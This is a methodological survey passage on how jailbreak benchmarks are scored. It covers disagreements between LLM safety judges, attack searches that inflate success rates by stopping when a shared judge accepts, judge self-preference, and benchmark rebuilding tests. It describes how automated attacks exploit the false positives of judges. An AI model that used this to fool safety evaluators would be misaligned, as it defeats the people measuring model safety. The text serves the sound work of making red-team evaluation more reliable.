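Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect without any attack. They asked Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times in the original wording. Phrase matching counted every request as broken, the classifier 80%, and the rubric judge 50%. One of the researchers read the answers without fixed criteria and estimated about 42%.

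### Why two audits of judges disagree

Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about how good today's judges are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) concludes that judges do little better than chance on answers to attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found that the best three of six judges agreed with people on 88% to 92% of answers in the JailbreakQR dataset. Both studies included HarmBench's judge.

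Most of the difference probably comes from how the answers were chosen. Schwinn and colleagues ran four attacks, plus plain requests with no attack, on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. This produced far too many answers to label, because one attack tries each request up to 10,000 times with small random changes. So they first ran StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge on every answer, and people labeled only the ones it classified as harmful, which gave 6,642 labels. To test four other judges, Schwinn and colleagues then took a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful and half harmless.

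This selection makes the test extremely hard, because it removes the plain refusals and leaves only harmless answers that a judge has already mislabeled as harmful. In a made-up set of 1,000 answers, 100 are harmful, 850 are plain refusals, and 50 are harmless but look harmful. A judge that gets 90% of the harmful answers right, all of the refusals, and 30% of the misleading ones is right 95.5% of the time. If the set contained only harmful and misleading answers, in equal numbers, the same judge would be right 60% of the time.

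The results for HarmBench's judge on four sets of answers fit this explanation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the JailMeter-Eva dataset and report the figure for it in *JailMeter*.

| Answers | How they were chosen | Accuracy of HarmBench's judge |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench validation data (Gao) | From HarmBench's own attacks and models | 90% |
| JailbreakQR (Mu) | Sampled with refusals included | 88% |
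| JailMeter-Eva (Huang and colleagues) | Answers with refusal phrases removed | 80% |
| Plain requests (Schwinn and colleagues) | Flagged by another judge, half harmful | 45% on one model, 58% on another |

JailMeter-Eva is useful because it leaves out refusals without using a judge to do so. Removing refusals makes judging harder, but HarmBench's judge still does better than chance. It caught 85% of the successes and wrongly flagged 21% of the failures as successes. If half the answers had been successes, its accuracy would have been about 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its actual accuracy was 80%, only slightly above the 78% that calling every answer a failure would score, because only 73 of the 330 answers are successes.

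Schwinn and colleagues attribute the poor results to attacks that distort the answers, differences between the target models, and kinds of harm that are hard to recognize. All three may contribute. But the 45% and 58% in the table are for plain requests with no attack, so attacks can't be the main reason accuracy is so low. The screening is a more likely cause. The models also differed from those in the other datasets, which may explain some of the low accuracy.

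#### What the screening hides

Schwinn and colleagues had people label only answers that the StrongREJECT judge had counted as successful attacks. In information retrieval terms, this is a pool with a single contributor. The audit therefore can't show how many real successes the judge missed. If an attack draws out harmful answers that the judge fails to recognize, the attack's score will be too low both before and after any correction.

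In one comparison, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, and the attack with the highest ASR fell to the lowest. That attack tries each request thousands of times, which would be expected to produce many false positives, and the fall is good evidence that its original score consisted largely of them. It is weaker evidence that the attack is the worst of the group, because the correction leaves out successes the judge missed, and the judge may miss more of them for some attacks than for others.

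Another difficulty is that the ASR counts broken requests, while the judge's precision applies to single answers. Multiplying them makes sense if the evaluation stops at the first answer the judge flags. If it instead collects ten flagged answers to a request, each with an independent 20% chance of being a real success, the chance that at least one is real is 89%. Schwinn and colleagues make a related point and recommend collecting several flagged answers per request.

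The audit also provides some evidence about the screening judge, though the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The paper reports 6,642 labels, which matches the sum of its two batches, but gives 6,442 in another passage. It reports 1,437 harmful answers, or 78%, but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The count is probably right and the percentages switched, because the paper also describes fewer answers at each higher level of harm. The judges' average accuracy over all requests is 57% in one place and 53% in another. Both figures are close to chance, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding.

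If the count is right, nearly four in five of the answers that StrongREJECT's judge flagged were harmless. This is compatible with the small average error that Souly and colleagues found for the same judge. When an attack makes thousands of attempts, real successes may be very rare among the answers it gets. Suppose one answer in 300 is harmful, and a judge flags 90% of the harmful answers and 1% of the harmless ones. Only 23% of the answers it flags will be harmful, even though it judges about 99% of all answers correctly.

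#### Agreement between judges

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues tested four judges and measured each one's accuracy on the answers that the other three all got wrong. For three of the judges, it was between 17% and 30%, compared with 51% to 59% overall. The judges make many of the same mistakes, so a majority vote would often repeat them. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

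Schwinn and colleagues propose keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70%. This would make scores more reliable for the remaining harms. But the benchmark's contents would then depend on four existing judges, which favors harms that those judges easily recognize. The 70% is also probably somewhat high, because they measured it on the same answers they used to choose the 41 requests.

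### Testing judges on their builders' data

People who build a new judge usually test it on a dataset they made themselves, which may reflect their own idea of what counts as a successful attack. Mu's study allows a rough test of whether this favors their judge, because each dataset in the study comes from a paper that also proposed one of the six judges.

The JailbreakQR dataset belongs to JADES, a judge that breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It has 400 answers from five attacks on four models, and Mu counted partly successful attacks as successes. JailMeter-Eva belongs to JailMeter, a judge that extracts the relevant parts of an answer and then decides whether they fully satisfy the request. Huang and colleagues labeled the data by the same strict standard, counting incomplete answers as failures. Mu ran every judge except HarmBench's,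 which is itself a model, on the same language model so that differences between models wouldn't affect the comparison of those five.

| Judge | Accuracy on JailbreakQR | Accuracy on JailMeter-Eva |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT's written rubric | 89.5% | 93.0% |

JADES came first on both datasets, on every measure that Mu used, so JailMeter didn't win on its own data. StrongREJECT is a useful comparison because its builders made neither dataset. JADES beat it by 2.8 points on JADES's own dataset and by 2.2 on JailMeter's. The 0.6-point difference amounts to only two or three answers. By F1, a score that combines precision with the share of successes caught, JADES's lead was larger on JailMeter's dataset, at 4.3 points against 2.7 on its own. These results show no sign that JADES won because of its own dataset.

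JailbreakQR also offers a small test of whether judges do better on questions from their own benchmarks. Its questions come from JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar, whose judges were among the six. Both did noticeably worse than the top three, and JailbreakBench's judge had the lowest F1 of all, so sharing a benchmark with the questions evidently didn't help much.

This is reassuring about two datasets, but a home advantage could still exist on others. Mu warns that a judge and its dataset may rest on the same assumptions, and gives more weight to results that hold on both datasets. JADES's leads over StrongREJECT were also small, at 11 answers out of 400 on one dataset and 7 out of 330 on the other. A ranking of attacks also depends on whether the judge's mistakes fall evenly across them, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

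JailMeter had done better in its builders' own test, where Huang and colleagues reported 97.3% accuracy for it on JailMeter-Eva and 80.9% for StrongREJECT. They didn't include JADES, which later beat JailMeter. They also ran both judges on GPT-4o mini, while Mu used a version of Qwen modified not to refuse harmful material. With GPT-4o mini, StrongREJECT's rubric caught only 26% of the successful attacks. Mu's figures imply that with Qwen it caught about 89% of them on the same dataset. The choice of model therefore made more difference to StrongREJECT than the 2.2 points separating it from JADES. A judge's published error rates apply to its instructions and model together, so anyone who moves the instructions to a newer model has to measure the error rates again.

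## Attacks that share a judge or a model with the benchmark

Many automated attacks include a judge that scores the target model's answers. The attack uses these scores to choose its next prompt and to decide when to stop. JailbreakBench bars submitted attacks from using its judge this way, but researchers who run their own evaluations can use the same judge to guide the attack and to measure its success. A small error rate in the judge can then produce a very large error in the reported attack success rate.

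### How a search collects a judge's mistakes

False positives build up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, and an attack that never works offers 100 answers to a request, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The judge is right about 98% of these answers, but the attack throws those away and keeps an exception.

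Now suppose the attack submits the answer its own judge accepted, and a different judge with the same 2% error rate decides whether the attack worked. The result depends on how many mistakes the two judges share.

| Judge that decides the result | Requests with a false success |
|---|---|
| The judge used in the search | 87% |
| Another judge that repeats half of its mistakes | 43% |
| Another judge whose mistakes are unrelated | 2% |

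A second judge therefore helps only where its mistakes differ from the first judge's, and the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often misjudged the same answers.

A judge's false alarms can also hide real successes. Suppose one answer in 200 is harmful, the judge flags every harmful answer, and the search stops at the first answer the judge flags. After up to 100 attempts per request, the reported ASR is 92%, but only a fifth of those successes are real, so the true ASR is about 18%. With a perfect judge, the same attack would have broken 39% of the requests. The false alarms ended many searches before they reached a harmful answer.

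More attempts would not improve the one-in-five ratio. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe the same limit for models that rewrite a computer program until it passes a set of tests. Repetition can't lower the chance that a wrong program passes, so it can't raise real accuracy past a ceiling. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that automatic and hand-checked accuracy both generally rose with more samples, but a gap between them remained.

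Real attempts are rarely independent, so the 87% can be too high or too low. Answers to the same request resemble one another, and a judge that gets one right will often get them all right. If a judge never errs on half of the requests and wrongly accepts 4% of answers to the other half, its average error rate is still 2%. But the share of requests with a false success falls to 49%. If the judge instead accepts either every harmless answer to a request or none, that share is 2% however many attempts the attack makes.

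A search guided by the judge's scores has the opposite effect. Each round builds on the answers that scored best, so later answers are more likely to fool the judge than early ones. The judge's error rate on ordinary answers will therefore be lower than its error rate on the answers the search ends up with.

### What an attack success rate is meant to estimate

It is legitimate for an attacker to use a judge, since a real attacker also has to decide which answers are useful. The framework of Chouldechova and colleagues helps to show where the error comes in. They treat an ASR as an estimate of a quantity that researchers should define in advance, much as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for a wider group of patients. The definition, which they call a probabilistic threat model, has three parts:

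1. a criterion, s, for which answers really count as successes;
2. a distribution of attackers' goals, which the benchmark's requests are supposed to represent;
3. the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can do.

Researchers also have to say how they combine several attempts at one goal. For an attack that gets K answers and needs only one to work, the quantity is

α = probability that s(Rₖ; P) = 1 for at least one of the answers R₁ to R_K

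where P is a request drawn from the distribution of goals. The judge doesn't appear in this definition because it is only a stand-in for s.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack method as a process that takes a model, a set of requests and a judge, and produces altered prompts. The evaluation may use the same model, requests or judge. Using the target model in the search is fair if real attackers could do so too. If the attack uses the benchmark's requests, the result may not carry over to new ones. If it uses the benchmark's judge, the ASR measures the attack's ability to satisfy that judge, which equals α only if the judge never disagrees with s.

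Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the underlying quantities to be worth comparing. Researchers violated this condition when they compared the best of 392 answers from one attack with a single answer from another, much like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova's team suggests trying 392 of the 500 prompts that the rival attack produced for each request during its search, and counting the request as broken if any of them worked.

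The other condition, measurement validity, requires each ASR to accurately measure what it is supposed to measure. Poorly chosen requests can violate this condition even if the judge is perfect. The 160 requests that Llama 2 often answered without an attack came from a study that had reported success rates of 31% to 52% on the unaltered requests, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate the policy for one request, arguably for seven, and not for two. Some of the apparent successes may therefore have been answers that the policy allowed.

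Judges can violate the condition too. In one earlier study they cite, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude 3 Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put the rates at 64% and 36%, reversing which model appeared more vulnerable.

#### One judge or two

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested what happens when one judge both selects and scores the answers. They gave Llama 2 13B Chat 100 requests and collected 49 answers per request at each of many sampling settings, which control how random the answers are. In one version, an attack counted as successful if the judge accepted any of the 49 answers. In the other, a separate scoring model picked the best answer and the judge scored only that one. The separate scorer led to "only a modest reduction" in attack success rate (ASR).

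This is weak evidence that sharing a judge is harmless. The scorer's developers trained it the same way as the judge, on different data from the same distribution, so the two probably make many of the same mistakes. The reduction also combines two effects that only human labels could separate. The judge may have rejected harmless answers that the scorer wrongly preferred, or the scorer may have passed over a real success.

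The experiment shows that an average success rate isn't enough to predict the effect of repeated attempts. On a single attempt, ASR stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But greater randomness gave more requests a small chance of success instead of almost none, so the ASR for the best of 49 answers rose even where the average hardly changed.

### A search that stops when the judge accepts

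*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) presents an automated search that rewrites prompts until a judge, the small model Qwen3-8B, accepts the target model's answer. The same judge's verdicts are also the reported results. The search reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on all 36 target models, including Qwen3-8B itself.

Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that if the judge wrongly accepts an answer, the search records the request as solved and never returns to it. In the 211 searches for which they kept query logs, the median number of queries to the target model was 24 and the maximum was 5,589. If the judge wrongly accepted 2% of harmless answers and its mistakes were independent, the chance of a false success would be 38% after 24 harmless answers and almost 100% after 5,589. The 2% is only an example, not an estimate of Qwen3-8B's error rate, but false successes are most likely on the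 requests that took the most queries.

The researchers rescored the answers that Qwen3-8B had accepted for the JailbreakBench and HarmBench requests, using each benchmark's written judging instructions, and every answer passed again. This check could have exposed false positives, but it didn't use the models that normally judge for the benchmarks or cover the answers Qwen3-8B had rejected. It therefore can't show whether the search missed real successes, or how often Qwen3-8B is wrong if the benchmarks' instructions lead to the same mistakes.

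The other check did include rejected answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed took 365 saved answers from five target models, aiming for 70% accepted and 30% rejected. They had Qwen3-8B, GPT-4 and Mistral Small 3.1 judge them all under the same instructions.

| Judge | Answers accepted | Rejected among the 237 that Qwen3-8B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 237 | – |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 223 | 23 (10%) |
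| GPT-4 | 189 | 54 (23%) |

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's counts, Qwen3-8B is the most lenient of the three judges, but they describe it as the strictest and conclude that either of the others would have raised their success rates. GPT-4 rejected 54 answers that Qwen3-8B accepted, while Qwen3-8B rejected only 6 that GPT-4 accepted. Alotaibi and Ahmed seem to have misread their table, because each judge's total is consistent across the pairwise comparisons only if Qwen3-8B is the most lenient.

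Subtracting 23 points from the reported 100% would be wrong, because more than half of the sample came from a single experiment on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 makes mistakes too, and a search that stopped at a false success might have found a real one later. But the check no longer supports the claim that the judge was too strict to inflate the results. The three judges also agreed much more on some targets than on others. On AdvBench requests, they were unanimous on 97% of 33 answers from GPT-4o mini and 61% of 33 answers from Grok 4.1 Fast.

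Alotaibi and Ahmed say the most valuable next step would be for people and a judge that was not used in the search to rescore a sample of the solved requests.

### When language models both rank and judge documents

Information retrieval has the same problem now that language models can judge relevance in place of human assessors. Such a model can also be the last stage of a search system, where it moves the documents it rates as relevant to the top. If the same model does both jobs, the system can score almost perfectly regardless of how human assessors would rate its results.

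The dispute sharpened after TREC's 2024 task on retrieval for chatbots. Upadhyay and colleagues reported that UMBRELA, an automatic judge that prompts GPT-4o, ranked the 75 runs much as human assessors did, with a tau of 0.89. They concluded that its judgments could replace fully manual ones. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that a few very poor runs make a high tau easy to reach. Among the best 20 runs, tau was only 0.51.

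Clarke's team designed one run to exploit the automatic judge, UMBRELA. They pooled the top documents from 15 preliminary runs and reordered them using GPT-4o's judgments. The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA but 28th under human assessment. The team didn't use UMBRELA's instructions, so sharing its underlying model was apparently enough to inflate the run's ranking.

This kind of ranking can bring real improvement. In another run, the same team used a language model to reorder the organizers' baseline, which rose from seventh to third under UMBRELA and from ninth to fourth under human assessment. Part of the gain may be real even when a system shares a model with the judge, so disqualifying such a system would also be unfair.

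Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using UMBRELA as its final step. They reordered all the runs by UMBRELA's judgments and scored the reordered runs both ways.

| Runs compared | Tau with human ranking, original runs | Tau after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Twelve of the reordered runs scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human assessment. This inflation is the clearest result. The changes in tau among the best 15 or 20 runs are small, and the humans judged only 27 topics. Clarke and Dietz also report a tau of −0.40 among the best five runs, which means seven of the ten pairs swapped places, but those runs probably differed very little.

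#### A bias toward language models or toward relatives?

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether language-model judges favor language-model rankers. They reordered BM25's top 100 passages for the topics of TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, using several language models. For comparison, they built artificial rankings directly from the human labels, one in the ideal order and others with deliberate errors. These are some of the nDCG@10 scores for 2019:

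| Ranking | Human judgments | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as ranker | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Ideal order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Ideal order with two pairs swapped | 0.713 | 0.783 |

The judge put the language-model ranker above the ideal order, which Balog and colleagues take as evidence of a substantial bias toward such rankers. But the ideal order is ideal only by the human labels. Any judge that disagrees with some of those labels will lower its score, even if it has no preference for language models. BM25 offers a comparison without this problem. Under human judgments, Gemini 1.5 Flash beat it by 0.241, and under Gemini 1.5 Pro by 0.235, so the judge didn't exaggerate the lead. (Scores close to 1 leave little room for a lead to grow, so this doesn't rule out a bias.)

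The signs that Gemini judges favor a Gemini ranker are firmer. On the 2020 topics, human judges placed the Gemini ranker third among the language-model rankers, while all three of the larger Gemini judges placed it first. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it a score of 0.933, compared with 0.917 for the ranker that people had placed first. This gap is small but statistically significant under Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments, whereas the human judgments showed no significant difference.

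Style doesn't seem to explain it. When Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't score the rewritten versions significantly higher. A judge and a ranker can rate the same documents as relevant without favoring the same writing style.

Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, turned eight rerankers from three families into judges. Each judge rated its own reranker highest, followed by others in its family and then the rest. A judge's preference for its own reranker is almost unavoidable, because a model that sorts documents by score and labels those above a threshold as relevant will always rank the relevant documents first. The preference for the rest of the family is more informative, because the method doesn't guarantee it.

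These judges did reasonably well by the usual standard, ranking TREC's submitted systems at least as accurately as UMBRELA did in about half of the comparisons. Good agreement with people across many systems therefore doesn't ensure that a judge is reliable when a comparison includes systems related to it.

### Preferences passed on through training

A model can also inherit a judge's preferences by learning from its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the trained copies against each other on two standard sets of open-ended questions.

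If a student wins a share a of its comparisons under its own teacher and b under the other student's teacher, its preference leakage score is

(a − b) / (a + b)

averaged over the two students in the pair. A score of 24% would mean, for example, that each student won 62% of the time under its own teacher and 38% under the other. For students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data:

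| Relation between judge and source of training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was not universal. With GPT-4o and Llama as teachers, the score was −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the other pair of students. This doesn't prove those judges were fair, because the score measures only how much two judges differ. It would also be close to zero if both favored the same kind of answer.

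A separate test with human labels gives more direct evidence of error. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers for which people had already picked the better one. One answer in each pair came from a "student" model, trained on the output of GPT-4 or a related model. GPT-4 wrongly chose its own student's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected it. Calibrating the judge on a held-out set cut this gap to 7.3 points, but changing the instructions didn't help.

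The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognizes a text won't reveal whether it favors its students. A small classifier, however, could tell which teacher a student had learned from 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style or format roughly halved the preference score for GPT-4o and Gemini, which suggests that part of the preference depends on style and format. The score also fell to 5.2% when the teachers supplied only preferences between pairs of answers.

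These percentages can't be assumed to hold for jailbreak benchmarks. Li and colleagues measured which of two answers a judge preferred, and found the least bias on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. Deciding whether an answer gives usable help with a specific harm may also depend less on taste. *CyclicJudge* (2026) offers some support. On a general chat test, three different models ranked first depending on which of five judges scored them, and a Qwen model tied for first when it judged itself, although it ranked last by consensus. On a test with instructions specific to its subject, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order.

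We still need to check how a judge was trained as well as which model it is. HarmBench's judge was trained on GPT-4's labels, so an attack that uses GPT-4 in its search may have an advantage under that judge, even though the two models come from different developers.

### Rescoring the saved answers

To test for a shared-judge advantage, researchers need the answers the attack rejected as well as those it kept. They can then proceed as follows:

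1. For every attack in the comparison, save each answer, the search judge's verdict on it, and the point in the search at which it appeared.
2. Choose a judge from another developer that didn't learn from the search judge's labels or answers, and use it to rescore the answer each attack finally submitted.
3. Have people label a random sample of the submitted answers from each attack, without knowing which attack produced them. Take extra answers from the longest searches and adjust for this in the totals.
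4. Have the new judge go through the rejected answers too, and have people read those it accepts, along with a random sample of those it doesn't.
5. Recalculate each attack's ASR and compare the new ranking with the old one.

The human reading in step 4 is essential. Without it, a request would count as broken whenever the new judge accepted any of 100 saved answers, and a 2% error rate in that judge would again produce false successes on 87% of requests.

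People are also needed because two judges can agree and both be wrong. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five recent models from three companies judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on. The tau between each model's ranking of nine chatbots and the users' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

They looked at 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear winner in the votes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked the winner in 22, and both got the same pair wrong, so checking one against the other did not catch the error. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and was right on 7 of them. Requiring a second judge to agree with it removed most of its mistakes but left verdicts on only 8 pairs.

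On individual answers, the three judges all disagreed with the user 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. Han and Kim caution that some users may have voted for the worse answer. A judge from another company wasn't necessarily neutral either, since GPT-6 Luna strongly favored Anthropic's models.

In the final comparison, the sign of a shared-judge advantage is an unequal drop, as in this made-up example:

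| Attack | Search judge | Unrelated judge | Estimate from human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which searched with this judge | 90% | 60% | 56% |
| B, which didn't | 70% | 66% | 64% |

A loses 30 points under the unrelated judge and B loses 4, so B takes the lead. The human labels give the same order, so the new judge is unlikely to be just biased against A. The labels don't show how good A could be, because some of its searches stopped at a false success. Measuring that requires resuming those searches with a different judge and their remaining attempts.

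## Testing a benchmark by leaving out one attack family at a time

Rescoring saved answers with an unrelated judge measures how much an attack gained from one part of a benchmark, the judge. But the attack may also have been used to choose the requests and select the prompts. To measure the combined effect, researchers can rebuild the whole benchmark without the attack, then score the attack on the rebuilt version. This adapts the leave-out-uniques test from information retrieval to red teaming.

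### The procedure

Researchers should leave out a whole family of similar attacks at a time, just as retrieval researchers leave out a whole team. If they left out only one attack, the similar attacks that remained would preserve most of its influence.

Attacks can be grouped into families by how they work. Maple and colleagues use a scheme with 17 mechanisms, grouped into eight categories and four families, and assign each attack to only one mechanism. This grouping can miss other connections, such as when two very different attacks used the same language model to write their prompts. The test is worth repeating with such attacks grouped together.

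For each family, the steps are:

1. List what only this family contributed. This can include attack prompts, votes (successes in trial runs that led the builders to keep a request or prompt), and answers used to train, choose or check the judge.
2. Delete these contributions.
3. Rebuild the benchmark by its original rules, filling any gaps with candidates the builders had rejected.
4. Use the rebuilt benchmark to score every attack again, including the family left out.
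5. Record the change in the family's ASR, the number of pairs of attacks that swapped places, and the rank correlation between the old and new tables.
6. Put the family back and move on to the next one.

Step 3 is necessary because later parts of a benchmark often depend on earlier ones. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (Craswell and Mitra, 2021) describes a collection for which assessors read the top ten documents from each run. A program then learned from their judgments and suggested more documents to read. Deleting one team's unique documents would have exaggerated that team's importance, since the program might have found them anyway, so the organizers reran the program without the team's documents. Likewise, a judge trained in several rounds, like HarmBench's, needs to be retrained without the attack family being left out.

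### An invented example

Suppose a benchmark has 200 handwritten requests and a judge trained on labeled answers from four families, with one attack in each. No attack influenced the requests, so leaving out a family changes only the judge. These are the invented attack success rates:

| Attack | Original judge | Without role-play | Without encoding | Without persuasion | Without string search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
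| Role-play | 56% | 54% | 57% | 56% | 56% |
| Encoding | 50% | 51% | 39% | 50% | 49% |
| Persuasion | 46% | 46% | 47% | 44% | 45% |
| String search | 42% | 41% | 43% | 42% | 40% |

Role-play, persuasion and string search each lose two points when left out and keep their ranks. Encoding loses 11 points when left out and falls from second to fourth, behind persuasion and string search.

Two of the six pairs of attacks switch order in the rebuild without encoding, so Kendall's tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The other three rebuilds have a tau of 1.

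Tau is not very informative for such a short table. Of the 24 possible orders of four attacks, nine have a tau of at least 0.33 with the original, so a random order would reach that value 37.5% of the time. In a long table, tau can stay close to 1 even when one attack falls many places. The family's change in score and the largest fall in rank are usually more informative.

The test also doesn't show which of the two scores for encoding attacks is right. The retrained judge may be missing real successes because it wasn't trained to read encoded answers, or the original judge may have learned from bad labels to count encoded nonsense as a success. People can settle this by labeling only the answers on which the two judges disagree.

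### Telling a drop from chance

Both judges scored the same 200 encoding answers. If 26 verdicts changed from success to failure and four changed the other way, the net loss would be 22 successes, or 11 percentage points. We can estimate how much this loss depends on the particular requests by drawing 200 of them at random with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all, and recalculating the loss. If we repeated this several thousand times, the middle 95% of results would run from about 6 to 16 points, so the choice of requests is very unlikely to explain the whole loss.

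Encoding's new rank is less certain because it is only four points behind string search with the retrained judge. If the two attacks succeeded on unrelated requests, string search would rank higher in about four out of five draws. In retrieval, Otero and colleagues likewise found that most drops in tau came from swaps between systems that did not differ significantly.

If the rebuild also changes the requests, researchers should draw from the full list of candidates and rerun both selections for every draw.

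Training a judge involves random choices too, so two judges trained on the same data will differ somewhat. Craswell and Mitra saved 32 versions of a search system during a single training run. They could pick two whose scores differed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.008), even though the versions differed only in when training stopped.

The way to measure this noise is to rebuild the benchmark several times with nothing removed. The organizers of TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track did this ten times, then ten more times for each team they left out. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* compares each ranking by MAP with the official one:

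| Collection | Tau, nothing removed | Largest fall | Tau, one team removed | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.980 to 0.992 | 1 or 2 places | 0.957 to 0.969 | 3 places |
| Passages | 0.988 to 0.997 | 1 or 2 places | 0.982 to 0.985 | 2 places |

Leaving out a team changed the document ranking slightly more than chance did, and the passage ranking barely more. These differences probably overstate the effect, because the figures for removing a team are the worst result among all the teams in each trial, while those for removing nothing come from a single rebuild.

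Variation in the target models' answers adds more noise. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports judge scores for ten answers to each prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Reusing saved answers avoids this problem, but each new prompt needs several answers.

### Jailbreak Distillation

The closest published test left out families of target models instead of families of attacks. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) set out to build a benchmark that was easy to update as new models and attacks appeared. They started with 200 HarmBench requests and four small open "development models": Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Gemma 2 9B from Google, and OLMo 2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI.

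Eight published attacks turned the requests into candidate prompts. Four of the attacks send a single message and four use a longer conversation, and each group was used to build a separate benchmark. The 500 candidates that broke the most development models were kept, with ties settled at random.

They tested the result on ten other models and compared it with three other ways of choosing 500 prompts from the same candidates. These are the results for single messages:

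| How they chose the prompts | Average ASR | Requests covered | Pairs of models told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 95% | 86.7% |
| Most development models broken | 81.8% | 77.5% | 71.1% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 100% | 84.4% |
| Best prompt for each request, then most models broken | 80.3% | 100% | 75.6% |

The last column is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Choosing the most successful prompts raised average ASR by almost 29 points, but the number of distinguishable pairs fell from 39 to 32, out of 45. When most prompts break most models, the models' scores can't differ much. In the conversation benchmark, the same method raised average ASR from 46.0% to 77.5%.

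#### What the bias analysis found

This method selects prompts based on the failures of particular models. Phang and colleagues had found that selecting prompts this way penalizes those models in ordinary language tests. Zhang and colleagues checked whether it also penalized related models. They removed both Llama models from the development set, rebuilt the benchmark, and rescored two of Llama's relatives. Then they did the same for Gemma. Rank 1 is the safest model.

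| Family removed | Related model | ASR before | ASR after | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% | 6th, 6th |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B with an added defense | 7.0% | 5.6% | 1st, 1st |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% | 5th, 4th |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% | 8th, 8th |

They concluded that there was no evidence of significant bias toward the development models' families. That is a fair description, but all four scores moved in the direction that construction bias predicts. The largest change was 1.6 points, or eight prompts out of 500. If the old and new prompts were independent samples, the margin of error on that change would be about 3.8 points either way, though the two sets probably share many prompts, which would make it smaller. The test would almost certainly have detected a bias of ten points against Gemma 2 27B, but it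 could easily have missed one of two or three points.

The four small drops aren't proof of bias either. Zhang and colleagues also found that average ASR rises with the number of development models, so removing any of them should lower ASR a little for every model. To isolate any bias, they would have to compare the drop for Llama's relatives with the drop for unrelated models, which they don't report.

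The high attack success rates make a bias harder to see. They averaged about 90% across the nine models other than the defended Llama model. A prompt chosen because it breaks Gemma can't add much to the rate for a Gemma relative if nearly every other prompt breaks that model too. The same bias could make a bigger difference on a benchmark with lower rates.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the 45 pairs of models swapped places after each change to the benchmark:

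| Change | Swapped pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts instead of 500 | 1 | 0.956 |
| Gemma removed | 2 | 0.911 |
| OLMo removed | 2 | 0.911 |
| Llama removed | 3 | 0.867 |
| Rebuilt without any of the original prompts | 4 | 0.822 |

OLMo is a useful control because none of the ten models Zhang and colleagues scored were related to it. Removing it caused as many swaps as removing Gemma and only one fewer than removing Llama. This similarity is the best evidence in the paper against a large bias in the ranking. Replacing all the prompts while keeping every development model caused even more swaps, but that test probably overstates the noise because the rebuilt version could not use the 500 best candidates.

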